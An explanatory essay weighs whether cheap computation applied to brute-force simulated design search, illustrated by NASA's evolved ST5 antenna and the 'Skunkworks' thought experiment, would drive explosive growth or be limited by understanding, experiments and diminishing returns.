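# Would a singularity driven by brute-force simulated design search be explosive or self-limiting?

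## What simulated design search is, and what "explosive" and "self-limiting" mean

In simulated design search, a computer program invents things by generating candidate designs, scoring each one in a simulation, and keeping or varying the best. If computation became extremely cheap, such programs might produce new technology faster than anyone could understand it. Writers disagree on whether progress would then keep accelerating or would still be limited by something that cheap computation does not supply, such as knowledge of how the world works.

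### The ST5 antenna

A well-known example is an antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three satellites weighing about 25 kilograms each, launched in March 2006. A contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, had designed an antenna using human expertise and design software. In parallel, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center and its partners had a program search for one. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes how the search worked.

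The antenna had to weigh under 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. At every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis, it had to radiate at least as strongly as an idealised antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It also had to reflect very little of the signal back down the feed line at two frequencies.

Each candidate was a small tree of commands for a cursor moving through space. One command moves the cursor forward and lays wire behind it, and the others turn it about the x, y or z axis. For example, "rotate-z(0.5236), forward(1.0, 0.032)" turns the cursor 30 degrees and lays one centimetre of wire with a radius of 0.032 centimetres. A fork in the tree makes a fork in the wire. The commands build one arm, and the program copies that arm three times around the axis. The *design space* is the set of all designs that the search could in principle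 propose, which here means every antenna that such trees can describe. It did not include dishes, because the engineers had already chosen wire antennas based on past experience.

The program tested each candidate in a *simulator*, software that predicts how a design would behave if built. The team used the Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC4). The satellite is 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which makes it slow to simulate, so the team replaced it with an infinite flat conducting surface and later checked the promising designs on a surface the size and shape of the satellite's top. That shortcut gave up some *fidelity*, meaning how closely a simulator's predictions match the behavior of the built design. A *surrogate model* is a different kind of shortcut, a fast learned approximation to a slow simulator or to experimental data. The ST5 team did not use one, but it could have run NEC4 on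 a hundred thousand antennas, trained a neural network to predict the scores, and used the network to discard candidates likely to score badly.

The *objective* is the quantity that the search tries to improve. Here it was a single number, lower being better:

F = reflection × gain × outliers

The reflection term is 1 when nothing bounces back, but the program gave no credit for improvements below 1.1 at each frequency, so the lowest the term goes in practice is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The gain and outlier terms both start at 1. The gain term grows with every shortfall below a target of 0.5 decibels, across roughly 800 directions, and the outlier term grows by 0.1 for each direction that falls below about zero decibels. Suppose a design reflects almost nothing but has a gain of only −0.5 decibels in ten directions. Its gain term is 1 + 0.1 × 10 × 1.0 = 2, its outlier term is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, and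 F is 1.21 × 2 × 2 = 4.84, four times the best possible score.

The required gain was zero, but the team aimed for 0.5 to allow for errors in the simulation. Because people can't bend wire exactly as designed, the program also scored each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and counted only the worst result.

Then the program bred the next generation. The tree version worked with 200 designs at a time and mutated them heavily. The team also ran a simpler version without forks, which stored an arm of four segments as 12 coordinates. It kept half of its 50 designs from each generation and made new ones by combining existing designs and occasionally changing a number slightly at random. It stopped after 100 generations, or sooner if the best score had not changed for 40. Neither version explained why one bent wire performed better than another.

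The best of the forked antennas met the requirements in a radio test chamber. It took about three person-months to design and prototype, compared with five for the contractor's antenna. Then NASA changed the orbit, and the satellites needed some signal straight along the antenna's axis, where a symmetrical four-armed antenna has none. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the team switched to a single arm, dropped the forks because they had proved hard to build precisely, rewrote the objective, and within a month had designed and prototyped the antenna that flew.

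Each satellite carries two antennas, one on top and one underneath. On a mock-up, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each kind reached 80%, and two evolved ones reached 93%. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, say they were fortunate that another group was working on the same problem by traditional methods. This makes the comparison unusually direct, though it should be discounted slightly because the two teams had somewhat different targets. The contractor had tuned its antenna for high gain near the horizon, which the mission managers wanted for the original orbit. NASA flew both kinds of antenna, according to a bibliographer's note on Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

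### Ways of searching

The ST5 program was an *evolutionary search*, which varies the better designs found so far and selects among the offspring.

*Exhaustive search* tries every design in the space. If each coordinate of the 12-coordinate antenna has 100 possible values, there are 10²⁴ designs, and simulating them all at a million a second would take about 32 billion years. A computer a trillion times faster would finish in under twelve days. But adding two more segments to the wire would add six coordinates, and the search would again take about 32 billion years, even on the faster computer.

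*Random search* tries designs at random and keeps the best. *Gradient-based search* calculates which small changes to a design would improve its score fastest, makes them, and repeats. It improves designs quickly, but it can get stuck on one that no small change improves, even when much different designs would score higher. *Guided search* uses a model, learned from data or written by a person, to propose which candidates to try next. *Brute-force search* is a loose term for any method that relies on trying many candidates and uses little knowledge of where the good ones are.

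Real projects mix these. For another NASA satellite, TDRS-C, Linden and colleagues ran about 150 evolutionary searches of up to 50,000 simulations each. They then improved each winner with up to 100,000 small random steps, and repeated this for the best 23, for a maximum of nearly 25 million simulations. One design exceeded the specification. The team tuned it slightly in a more accurate simulator and built it, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation. This is about as close to brute force as antenna design gets, but the engineers had already decided that the antenna would be a row of crossed rods, with sizes and spacings inside ranges they considered reasonable.

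### Understanding

NEC4 works because physicists found equations for electromagnetism that also hold for wire shapes nobody has tried. *Understanding* here means a compact model like this, one that correctly predicts untried cases, whether a person or a machine holds it. A table of ten million simulated antennas may be useful, but it doesn't qualify because it can't predict how an antenna outside the table will perform. A neural network trained on that table might qualify if its predictions for new antennas are correct, even if no engineer can explain how it works.

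*Human understanding* is narrower, covering only what people can grasp, explain and reuse. The ST5 team understood electromagnetism better than it understood its own antenna. Lohn and colleagues call the forked design "organic-looking" and doubt that an expert would have produced it. The evolved commands did not make the design easier to understand, since they included up to a dozen rotations in a row where two would have done. People who argue that progress must wait for understanding could mean either kind, and the difference matters because a machine could have the broad kind and leave people with very little of the narrow kind.

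### Four shapes of growth

If an index of technological capability starts at 1 and doubles in its first year, its later growth depends on the shape of the curve.

| Year | S-curve (ceiling of 100) | Exponential | Double exponential | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 8 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 41 | 148 |
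| 5 | 25 | 32 | 174 | infinite |
| 10 | 92 | 1,024 | 65 million | – |

The exponential doubles every year. In the double exponential, the number of doublings per year grows by 20% a year. In the last column, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 years. The S-curve starts like an exponential and flattens as it nears its ceiling. Knowledge might follow an S-curve if nature holds only a finite number of useful facts, because new ones would get harder to find as fewer remained (Sandberg, 2009, *An overview of models of technological singularity*).

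At year two the four columns are hard to tell apart, and real measurements are much noisier than these.

*Explosive growth* is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. This includes double exponential growth and finite-time singularities, but not S-curves or plain exponential growth, however steep. The economists Trammell and Korinek draw a similar line in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. They distinguish a permanent rise in the growth rate, like the Industrial Revolution's step from near zero to over two percent a year, from two kinds of explosion. In a "Type I" explosion the growth rate rises without bound, and in a "Type II" explosion output becomes infinite at a finite date.

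Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026. The population was still finite when the paper came out in October 2026, a month before that date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats such a date as a sign that the model must break down before then. It also proves that a feedback loop cannot produce a singularity if each trip around it takes at least some fixed minimum time, no matter how much each trip adds, though growth can still be explosive. Any loop that includes a factory or a launch pad presumably has such a minimum, so the double exponential seems more plausible for physical technology.

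Raising a design's efficiency from 38% to 93% is a large but one-time gain, because efficiency cannot exceed 100% and later searches can add at most seven percentage points. If cheap computation produced a thousand such gains in one year and then no more, technology would reach a higher level and then grow at its old rate. The growth rate would stay higher only if gains kept coming, and growth would be explosive only if they came ever faster.

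*Self-limiting progress* is progress that does not keep accelerating, however much computation people add, because something else sets its pace. It can still be fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that running the existing curve ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into every year without changing the curve's shape.

### How this differs from an intelligence explosion

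Most writing on the technological singularity, a term popularised by Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, is about machines that redesign their own minds. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better designer, which could build a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion. Sandberg found nine meanings of "singularity" in use and listed the intelligence explosion separately from "self improving technology", in which better technology of any sort speeds up the development of further technology. A runaway process driven by simulated design search belongs in the second category.

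An intelligence explosion and a design search differ in what improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models the quality of AI software, and in one of its calculations each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, because the software is also doing the research. In the design-search scenario, antennas, engines and alloys improve, but the search program might never become smarter. When the orbit changed for ST5, people edited the program's design space and objective and ran it again, but the program itself did not become smarter. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a "speed explosion", a rapid increase in computational resources, from an explosion of intelligence. Only a speed explosion is needed to start a design search at enormous scale.

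*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, an online essay about what people could do with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power, describes a version of this called "Skunkworks". It would apply the kind of search that produced the ST5 antenna to larger things, such as rocket engines. Each simulation gets a million times more computation, and the search tries 1,000 variations of each design for 1,000 generations, which together account for the full trillion. The author is enthusiastic about most of the essay's ideas, but on whether this one would be a big deal, writes, "I'm not sure it would be." The essay then suggests nanomachines and weapons of mass destruction as possible products, and also suggests having a trained AI choose the variations in place of blind mutation. That would turn the brute-force search into a guided one, and if that AI also kept improving, the two scenarios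 would start to merge.

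## The case for an explosion

The case for runaway progress begins with how long it takes to find out whether something works. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, noted that animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection allows, and natural selection works only through trials in the real world. A population of hares can test a thicker coat only by growing one and living through winters in it, whereas people can imagine the winter and pack a blanket. Vinge estimated that this ability to simulate events in our heads lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He expected machines to run such simulations much faster still, causing a change as great as the one that separates people from other animals.

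The antenna searches illustrate how much faster machines can test designs than engineers can. The team that designed the TDRS-C antenna allowed for nearly 25 million simulations. An engineer who built and measured one real antenna a day would need about 68,000 years to test that many.

In 1998 Vinge restated the argument in a reply to critics, which Hanson (1998) quotes in *Singularity*. Vinge now put the human advantage over natural selection at several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and thought the further speedup from machines could plausibly make progress look vertical compared with the human phase. He said he was arguing mostly by analogy with the past, but the analogy rests on a single earlier jump. That jump also involved more than speed, because people choose which what-ifs are worth running and tell each other the results. The economist Robin Hanson objected that computers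 had already become vastly faster without much effect on the pace of progress.

Hal Finney, a programmer in the same online discussion, gave Vinge some support by pointing out that machine simulations would be faster, larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything a person can imagine. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion the year before and could examine billions of positions without a mistake. He also suggested that simulation tools are probably too primitive to matter much until they pass some threshold, which would explain why faster computers had not yet transformed the economy.

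The threshold makes the argument hard to refute, because whenever no acceleration appears, its defenders can say that computers are still too slow. But Finney did suggest roughly where the threshold might lie. He expected the total power of the world's computers to overtake that of human brains within a few decades. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, he thought it plausible that the world's ability to solve problems would grow roughly in step with its computing power. It is doubtful that brute-force search would meet that condition, because by definition it has little guidance on where to look.

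### A very fast dog

Vinge saw the essence of the singularity as the creation of minds greater than ours, not just faster ones. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Without greater minds, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed."

Vinge took the same view of nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. In his 1998 replies, he agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not produce a singularity. Tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. Vinge, who made the simulation argument famous, therefore believed it only for simulations run by something smarter than people. Anyone who applies the argument to design search has to explain why a search program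 would achieve more than a dog's mind running at high speed.

Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. In what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold improvement in computers then adds the same fixed amount, so a trillionfold improvement adds only twelve such steps. He did not claim this was true, but he suggested testing it by watching how people build large systems. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they kept using ordinary, deterministic software engineering, but if they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the singularity was probably coming.

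Evolutionary search is a method of that kind. So, loosely, are neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line. By Vinge's test, developments since 1998 have favored a singularity, but he called the test speculation and it should not carry much weight.

### Designing ahead

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had already made an argument that depends less on superhuman minds. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described *automated engineering*, in which a person states what a product should do and computers work out the detailed design with little or no help. He expected this to come from programs built for technical problems, which would not need to understand people or hold a conversation.

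One of Drexler's examples was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a space-combat game tournament. The program tested candidate fleets in simulated battles, and the strange-looking fleet it produced beat the human players' fleets.

In a more practical example, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison used evolutionary search to design diesel engines. According to their press release, their computer models sorted through billions of combinations of factors and found designs that used less fuel and polluted less. The Foresight Institute's *Automated Engineering with Genetic Algorithms* presented this as an early case of what Drexler had predicted. The result is good because engine designers often have to trade fuel economy against pollution. But it improves one well-studied machine, much like the ST5 antenna.

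Drexler's other idea, *design ahead*, addresses the worry that building things is slow. Engineers can use known science to design products that nobody yet has the tools to make. The tools Drexler had in mind were assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that would build things by putting molecules in place one after another. If the designs were ready, the products could follow soon after the first assembler.

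Fast simulated search would create an enormous backlog of unbuilt designs. If programs produced a decade's worth of designs every month, and the assemblers needed to build them took ten years to arrive, 1,200 years' worth of designs would be waiting. Building them would look like an explosion from the outside, whatever happened afterwards. That would still depend on someone inventing the assembler, and on the designs working even though none had ever been built.

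Drexler's argument about molecular machines is probably the best reply to the complaint that simulators are no better than the knowledge built into them. He distinguished science, whose discoveries nobody can predict, from engineering, which works out what known laws allow. He argued that the laws governing ordinary atoms and molecules were already well enough established for people to design molecular machines. If he is right, designers of these machines lack computation more than knowledge, and cheap computation would supply what they need. The basic knowledge needed for a great many products may already exist.

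### Searching without understanding

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, went further than Drexler and proposed design without any understanding. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that engineers use only systems whose behavior they can foresee, and that these are a tiny fraction of possible systems. To explore the rest, he suggested running huge numbers of very simple programs, seeing what each does, and keeping any that are useful.

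Wolfram's standard example is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new color that depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible colorings, and a rule must assign black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram ran them all. Many settle into something dull, such as stripes. But rule 30, started from a single black cell, produces a pattern whose middle column looks random and passes standard statistical tests for randomness. Wolfram's company used it for years to generate random numbers in its Mathematica software. Allowing a third color raises the number of rules to 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and abundant computing power would make it easy to search that many.

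Wolfram also used a search to find a single equation from which all of standard logic follows:

((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r

The dot stands for the NAND operation, which is false only when both inputs are true. A theorem-proving program confirmed that the equation is sufficient. The proof is a long chain of small steps that gives little idea of why such a short equation is enough.

These examples rest on an idea that Wolfram calls *computational irreducibility*. He argued that for many programs, including some very simple ones, no calculation can predict the outcome faster than running the program step by step. If most useful systems are like this, nobody will ever have a compact model of them. On this view, search is the only way to find most possible designs, and people who insist on understanding a design first limit themselves to a small fraction of them.

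Rule 30 is weak evidence for such a bold claim. When Wolfram runs a program, he is looking at the finished product, so he doesn't need a simulator that could be wrong. EURISKO's war game and Deep Blue's chess are similar, because a game consists entirely of its rules. But a program can only test a description of an engine, which may be wrong. Wolfram's searches also had targets that were easy to check. A computer can test in a fraction of a second whether a sequence looks random, but nobody knows how to write a comparably quick test for whether a molecule will cure dementia.

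### Skunkworks

The most detailed version of the brute-force scenario is the Skunkworks project from *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which the philosopher and AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo posted in March 2021. In the story, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Kokotajlo asks what people could build over the next five years using the ideas they already had.

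Four of the five answers are ways of making AI, such as training a model called OmegaStar on tens of thousands of video games. The fifth, Skunkworks, is a way of designing physical things, and Kokotajlo credits the idea to the AI researcher Connor Leahy. Besides the ST5 antenna, Kokotajlo had in mind the simulations that SpaceX used in developing its Raptor rocket engine. A copy of OmegaStar might choose the variations and might even help run the tests.

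The search is smaller than it sounds. A thousand variations over a thousand generations is a million candidates, and the TDRS-C team allowed for about 25 times as many on ordinary computers. Skunkworks adds the ability to search that widely among things that take a great deal of computation to simulate, such as rocket engines.

The millionfold increase in computation for each simulation would also add much less than a millionfold increase in detail. A typical simulation of flowing gas divides space into small cells and time into short steps. Halving the width of the cells requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many steps, so 16 times the work. At that rate, a millionfold increase makes the cells about 32 times narrower. This would greatly help rocket engineers, who now have to use approximate formulas for the smallest swirls of burning gas, but the simulation still wouldn't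 reproduce the engine exactly.

Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the fairy's visit would lead to transformative AI within the five years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He lowered this to 80% after talking to people who disagreed. Both estimates cover all five projects, and the other four aim at AI directly, so neither is a forecast for Skunkworks alone. In the essay, Kokotajlo doubted that Skunkworks would be a big deal, but later wrote that all five projects would probably produce something transformative. The doubt seems to be his more considered view, since he repeated it when challenged.

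### The argument in the comments

One reviewer, commenting under the post, liked the question but complained that the examples list inputs and leave out outcomes. Readers learn how much computation goes into Skunkworks but have to assume that something amazing comes out. The reviewer thought the example could be reduced to a remark that more computation would presumably help with engineering simulations.

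Kokotajlo largely accepted this, replying that, mostly for lack of space and time, the essay describes the projects and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. Kokotajlo also welcomed the idea of two further essays, one spelling out the outcomes and one explaining why none of the projects would work.

The reviewer is right, and the gap is serious. To argue that searching a million candidates would lead to an explosion, someone has to estimate how much better the best of a million rocket engines would be than the best of a thousand. If it would be 3% better, Skunkworks is a useful service for rocket companies. The argument is much stronger if the larger search would find a kind of engine nobody has thought of, and would do the same for batteries and drugs.

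A commenter who had worked in aerospace wrote that a shortage of good experimental data holds back work on many problems in the field. One example is propellant slosh, the way liquid fuel moves around inside a tank in weightlessness. A faster computer can solve a model of slosh more quickly, but engineers can't tell whether the model is right without good measurements of real slosh. Simulating the fuel molecule by molecule might get around this, but it would take even more computation and could run into the same shortage of data about how molecules interact. The commenter expected a strong push to collect the missing data in the fairy's world. But faster computers don't speed up physical experiments, which could easily take longer than the scenario allows.

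Kokotajlo largely agreed and conceded that even the full trillionfold increase would not make simulations perfectly accurate, but argued that they don't have to be. Engineers already find simulations accurate enough to be useful, so better ones should be more useful. On whether they would be useful enough to transform the world, Kokotajlo said, "Yeah, I don't know."

Another comment in the thread suggests a stronger defense. OpenAI trained a robotic hand called Dactyl in a physics simulation and randomly varied the simulation's settings so that the hand would learn to cope with different conditions. The ST5 team did something similar on a small scale when it scored each antenna with random errors in its bends. A search can therefore succeed with an imperfect simulator if it looks for designs that work across a range of simulated conditions, but real conditions have to fall within that range.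 Engineers know roughly how large the errors in bending wire are, but they may not know how wrong their model of slosh is, or in what direction.

In the discussion of *Review of fun with 12 OOMs of compute*, Kokotajlo explained that the trillionfold increase in compute was a thought experiment and that nothing close to it was likely anytime soon. He argued that if a trillionfold increase would almost certainly be enough for transformative AI, then a millionfold increase is more likely to be enough than people might have thought. One reviewer was not persuaded, and compared this to showing that something can be done with a trillion dollars and expecting people to conclude that a million might be enough.

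The reviewer has a point about Skunkworks. A millionfold increase in computing power would be enough for the finer simulations or the million candidates, but not both. Splitting it evenly would allow a thousand candidates, each simulated with cells less than six times narrower than today's, which would be about a good year's progress for an engineering department.

### A more recent defense

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of the explosive view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. One of its online supplements, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, treats living things as impressive nanoscale engineering that hints at what a smarter designer could make. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, on existing hardware, superintelligent machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, fast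 enough to do a year's worth of human thinking in under an hour.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine that thinks much faster than people would still have to spend some time on physical tests. The faster it thinks, the more these tests matter. During a week-long test, a machine 10,000 times faster than a person could do about 190 years' worth of thinking. It could use that time to make the next test as informative as possible, so it would presumably need far fewer tests than people do. But this advantage comes from intelligence, which a program that mutates wires at random doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares are making Vinge's argument, in which something very clever runs the simulations, and it lends little support to the idea that brute force would be enough.

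### Six premises

The brute-force version therefore has to be put together from several people's work, and nobody quoted here defends all of it. It needs six premises:

1. Computation becomes so cheap that simulating one more candidate costs almost nothing.
2. Trying many more candidates keeps turning up much better designs, and does so across most of technology, including fields much harder to search than antennas.
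3. Simulators remain accurate for the unusual designs that searches tend to favor, or more computation is enough to make them accurate.
4. People or machines can build and test the winning designs quickly enough that factories and laboratories do not set the pace.
5. Engineers can go on using, combining and improving designs that nobody understands.
6. The new designs make computation cheaper or searches more effective, by enough that technology's growth rate keeps rising.

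The whole scenario starts from the first premise. Together with the next four, it implies a burst of new technology that could be very large. Only the sixth, a feedback loop for which the roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote equations, turns the burst into explosive growth. If a capable AI guided the search, the argument could rely on a weaker second premise, because the search would waste fewer candidates, and perhaps on a weaker fourth, because it would need fewer tests.

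## The case that understanding sets the pace

People who expect progress to be self-limiting mostly accept that computers will keep getting faster, but doubt that this is enough to make progress explosive. They make three independent claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that computation does not supply better methods. The second is that cheaper calculation raises output once, without permanently raising the growth rate. The third is that search uses up a fixed stock of possibilities until science adds to it.

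### Very fast insects

In a 1998 reply to Vinge, the AI researcher Alexander Chislenko supposed that programmers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and that forty years later they would have a million times more memory and speed. If nothing else changed, he wrote, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects." Going further would take better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or machines would have to evolve.

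Chislenko saw great promise in evolutionary search, but he expected it to be less useful where each round of testing is slow, as with spaceship control systems, or where mistakes are disastrous, as with nuclear power plant software. Simulation can speed up the testing, but it does less to reduce the danger. Even if a program evolved a million reactor controllers overnight, someone would still have to be convinced that the best one was safe.

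The philosopher Max More made a similar point about human minds. A mind that worked like ours but much faster would still have to wait for the results of experiments and rely on the cooperation of slower people, and it would be no better at following long chains of reasoning. He thought a few such minds would make little difference, and millions of them working together would bring swift improvements but no sharp break with the past, since people can already get more thinking done by dividing a problem among many researchers. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity," because he did not think speed would change much without better ideas about intelligence.

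A search program is more limited than More's fast mind because it can't detect that it is searching in the wrong place. The ST5 program, for example, could not have produced a dish antenna on any computer, however fast.

The best reply is that more computation sometimes turns a poor method into a good one. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun on why neural networks had not previously broken records in speech recognition: "they were not big enough." In this case, making the networks much bigger did make them good at the task. Walsh, a computer scientist who doubts that there will be a singularity, answered that people had made all the improvements to the learning algorithms. A system can get better at recognizing speech without getting better at improving itself.

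That was a fair description of 2016. In 2026, another skeptic, Tom Reed, opened *The Goodhart Singularity* by saying that AI systems are starting to build themselves. Chislenko's objection is therefore strong against blind search in a fixed design space but much weaker against systems that learn.

### A jump in output

Hanson's objection was economic, and it would apply even if computers had excellent methods. When calculation gets cheaper, everything people use it to produce gets cheaper too, and output rises. But a one-time fall in cost raises output only once.

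If calculation made up a tenth of all costs in the economy and suddenly became free, the same resources could produce about 11% more. In an economy growing at 3% a year, that is less than four years' growth, and the economy would then go back to growing at 3%. People would also find new uses for free calculation, so the actual increase would be larger, but it would still happen only once.

Hanson's evidence was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, computers had been making engineers more capable, yet the doublings had not sped up. He argued that design tasks had become harder as the engineers improved. He saw the same pattern in schools, which teach the most valuable concepts first, and in factories, where workers improve more slowly the longer they have done a job.

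Damien Sullivan, who took part in the same discussion, thought Hanson's opponents had a point about chips. Engineers use each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted that they could have designed the latest ones without the earlier ones. Without this feedback, Moore's law might have slowed down. But Sullivan saw no reason why this feedback should produce explosive growth rather than the exponential growth already visible.

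Finney's threshold partly answers this, since decades of steady doubling below it would reveal little about what happens above it. Hanson was willing to suppose that computers would come to dominate the economy and that their total power would keep growing at its usual rate. Output might then double every two years, or grow about 41% a year. This would transform the world, but growth that stayed at that rate would not be explosive.

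Hanson also conceded that growth may speed up as the world economy gets bigger, in which case a jump in output would raise the growth rate somewhat. This didn't worry him because the same process had been going on for thousands of years, so he saw no reason to expect more than the historical trend. But that trend was itself accelerating, which makes his argument less reassuring.

Finney expected new ideas to come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than people can put into practice, and that how fast they can absorb changes has long limited growth. More gave the example of office computers, which businesses used widely for decades before reorganizing their work enough to raise productivity noticeably.

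If Hanson is right, Drexler's backlog of unbuilt designs is normal, and a search program that made it a thousand times longer would not help much unless the new designs were far better than the ones people already ignore.

### A fixed stock of possibilities

How much better they would be depends on what is left to find. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, worked out a mathematical answer after studying the history of sugarcane breeding. Breeders grow thousands of seedlings and keep the best, which is brute-force search done in a field instead of a simulator. In the model, each trial is a random draw from a distribution of possible yields, and farmers adopt the best draw only if it beats the variety they already grow.

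Suppose that every possible variety yields at least 50 tonnes per hectare and that the average is 60. Suppose also that yields follow an exponential distribution, the one that Evenson and Kislev use as their example, in which high yields get steadily rarer. The expected yield of the best of *n* varieties is then

50 + 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

| Varieties tried | Expected best yield (tonnes) | Expected gain from one more (tonnes) |
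|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 10 | 79 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 102 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 194 | 0.00001 |

After the first few trials, each tenfold increase in trials adds about 23 tonnes. Other distributions would give larger or smaller gains. This pattern has the same shape as Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint".

Trials cost money, so breeders stop running them when the expected gain gets too small, and the technology stagnates. If farmers already have a variety that yields 80 tonnes, a new seedling has a 1 in 20 chance of beating it, and the expected gain is half a tonne. At 110 tonnes, the chance is about 1 in 400 and the expected gain is 25 kilograms.

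Basic research can restart stalled progress by raising the whole distribution of potential yields, widening it, or opening up a new one. Evenson and Kislev show that if science raises the distribution by a constant amount each year and breeders run a constant number of trials, yields settle into rising at the same rate as the distribution. When yields lag far behind what science has made possible, new seedlings often outyield the current variety and yields catch up. Progress slows when yields get far ahead, because new seedlings rarely do better.

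More trials raise the level of technology without changing that long-run rate. If science adds one tonne a year in the sugarcane example, going from a thousand trials a year to a million would lift yields by about 69 tonnes, after which they would again rise by one tonne a year. Even if breeders increased the number of trials tenfold every year, yields would rise by only about 24 tonnes each year, so the percentage growth rate would fall. For search alone to produce an explosion here, the number of trials would have to grow much faster than exponentially.

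The history of sugarcane in Barbados fits the model fairly well. Once breeders knew how to make cane flower, they could cross plants at random and select from the seedlings. The island's research station released ten important varieties by this method between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began deliberately crossing plants to combine particular traits, which produced 14 commercially important varieties in ten years. The new program needed about 1,800 seedlings for each of its first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. During the same decade, the old program needed 13,000 per success.

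This evidence comes from one crop at one research station, and the numbers are small. But the two programs ran side by side, so the comparison is good, and the rise from 1,800 to 2,700 suggests that the new stock of possibilities was already running out.

The model also supports a good argument against its pessimistic conclusion. Evenson and Kislev call a technology "exhausted" when further trials would cost more than they are worth, so cheaper trials can make an exhausted technology worth exploring again. If simulation made trials almost free, engineers could reopen every exhausted field they know how to simulate, all at once. The resulting burst of progress would be temporary but could be very large.

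It is also unclear how much the growth of the stock depends on understanding. The Barbados breeders learned to cross sugarcane deliberately without a deep theory of it. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines widened its distribution by collecting 15,000 varieties of rice. A search program might similarly add new kinds of parts to its design space, or learn from earlier results where the good designs are.

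Evenson and Kislev also assume that science advances at a constant rate. If machines could speed up science as much as they speed up search, their model would allow an explosion. Skeptics of an explosion therefore need a reason to think that machines can't speed up science that much.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively.

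They considered this unlikely because of what they called the *complexity brake*. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they tend to need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it. The billions of transistors in a computer's memory are identical, so an engineer who understands one understands them all. But evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for its own task, so a neuroscientist who has worked out one circuit still has to work out the next. Kling quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake* and argues that the same is true of cancer, of other diseases with both genetic and environmental causes, and of macroeconomics.

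Wolfram also believed that compact models have limits, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that people should search without them. The two positions conflict most where a search needs a simulator. Nobody can test a million drugs on a simulated liver until someone understands livers well enough to write the simulation.

A reader of Kling's post objected that science sometimes makes the world simpler, as Newton did. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both happen, and no one has a good way to predict which will happen next. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil accepts that without the right software a powerful computer is just "an extremely fast calculator", but says that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially too. Understanding could still limit the pace unless the amount scientists need to know grows more slowly than their knowledge.

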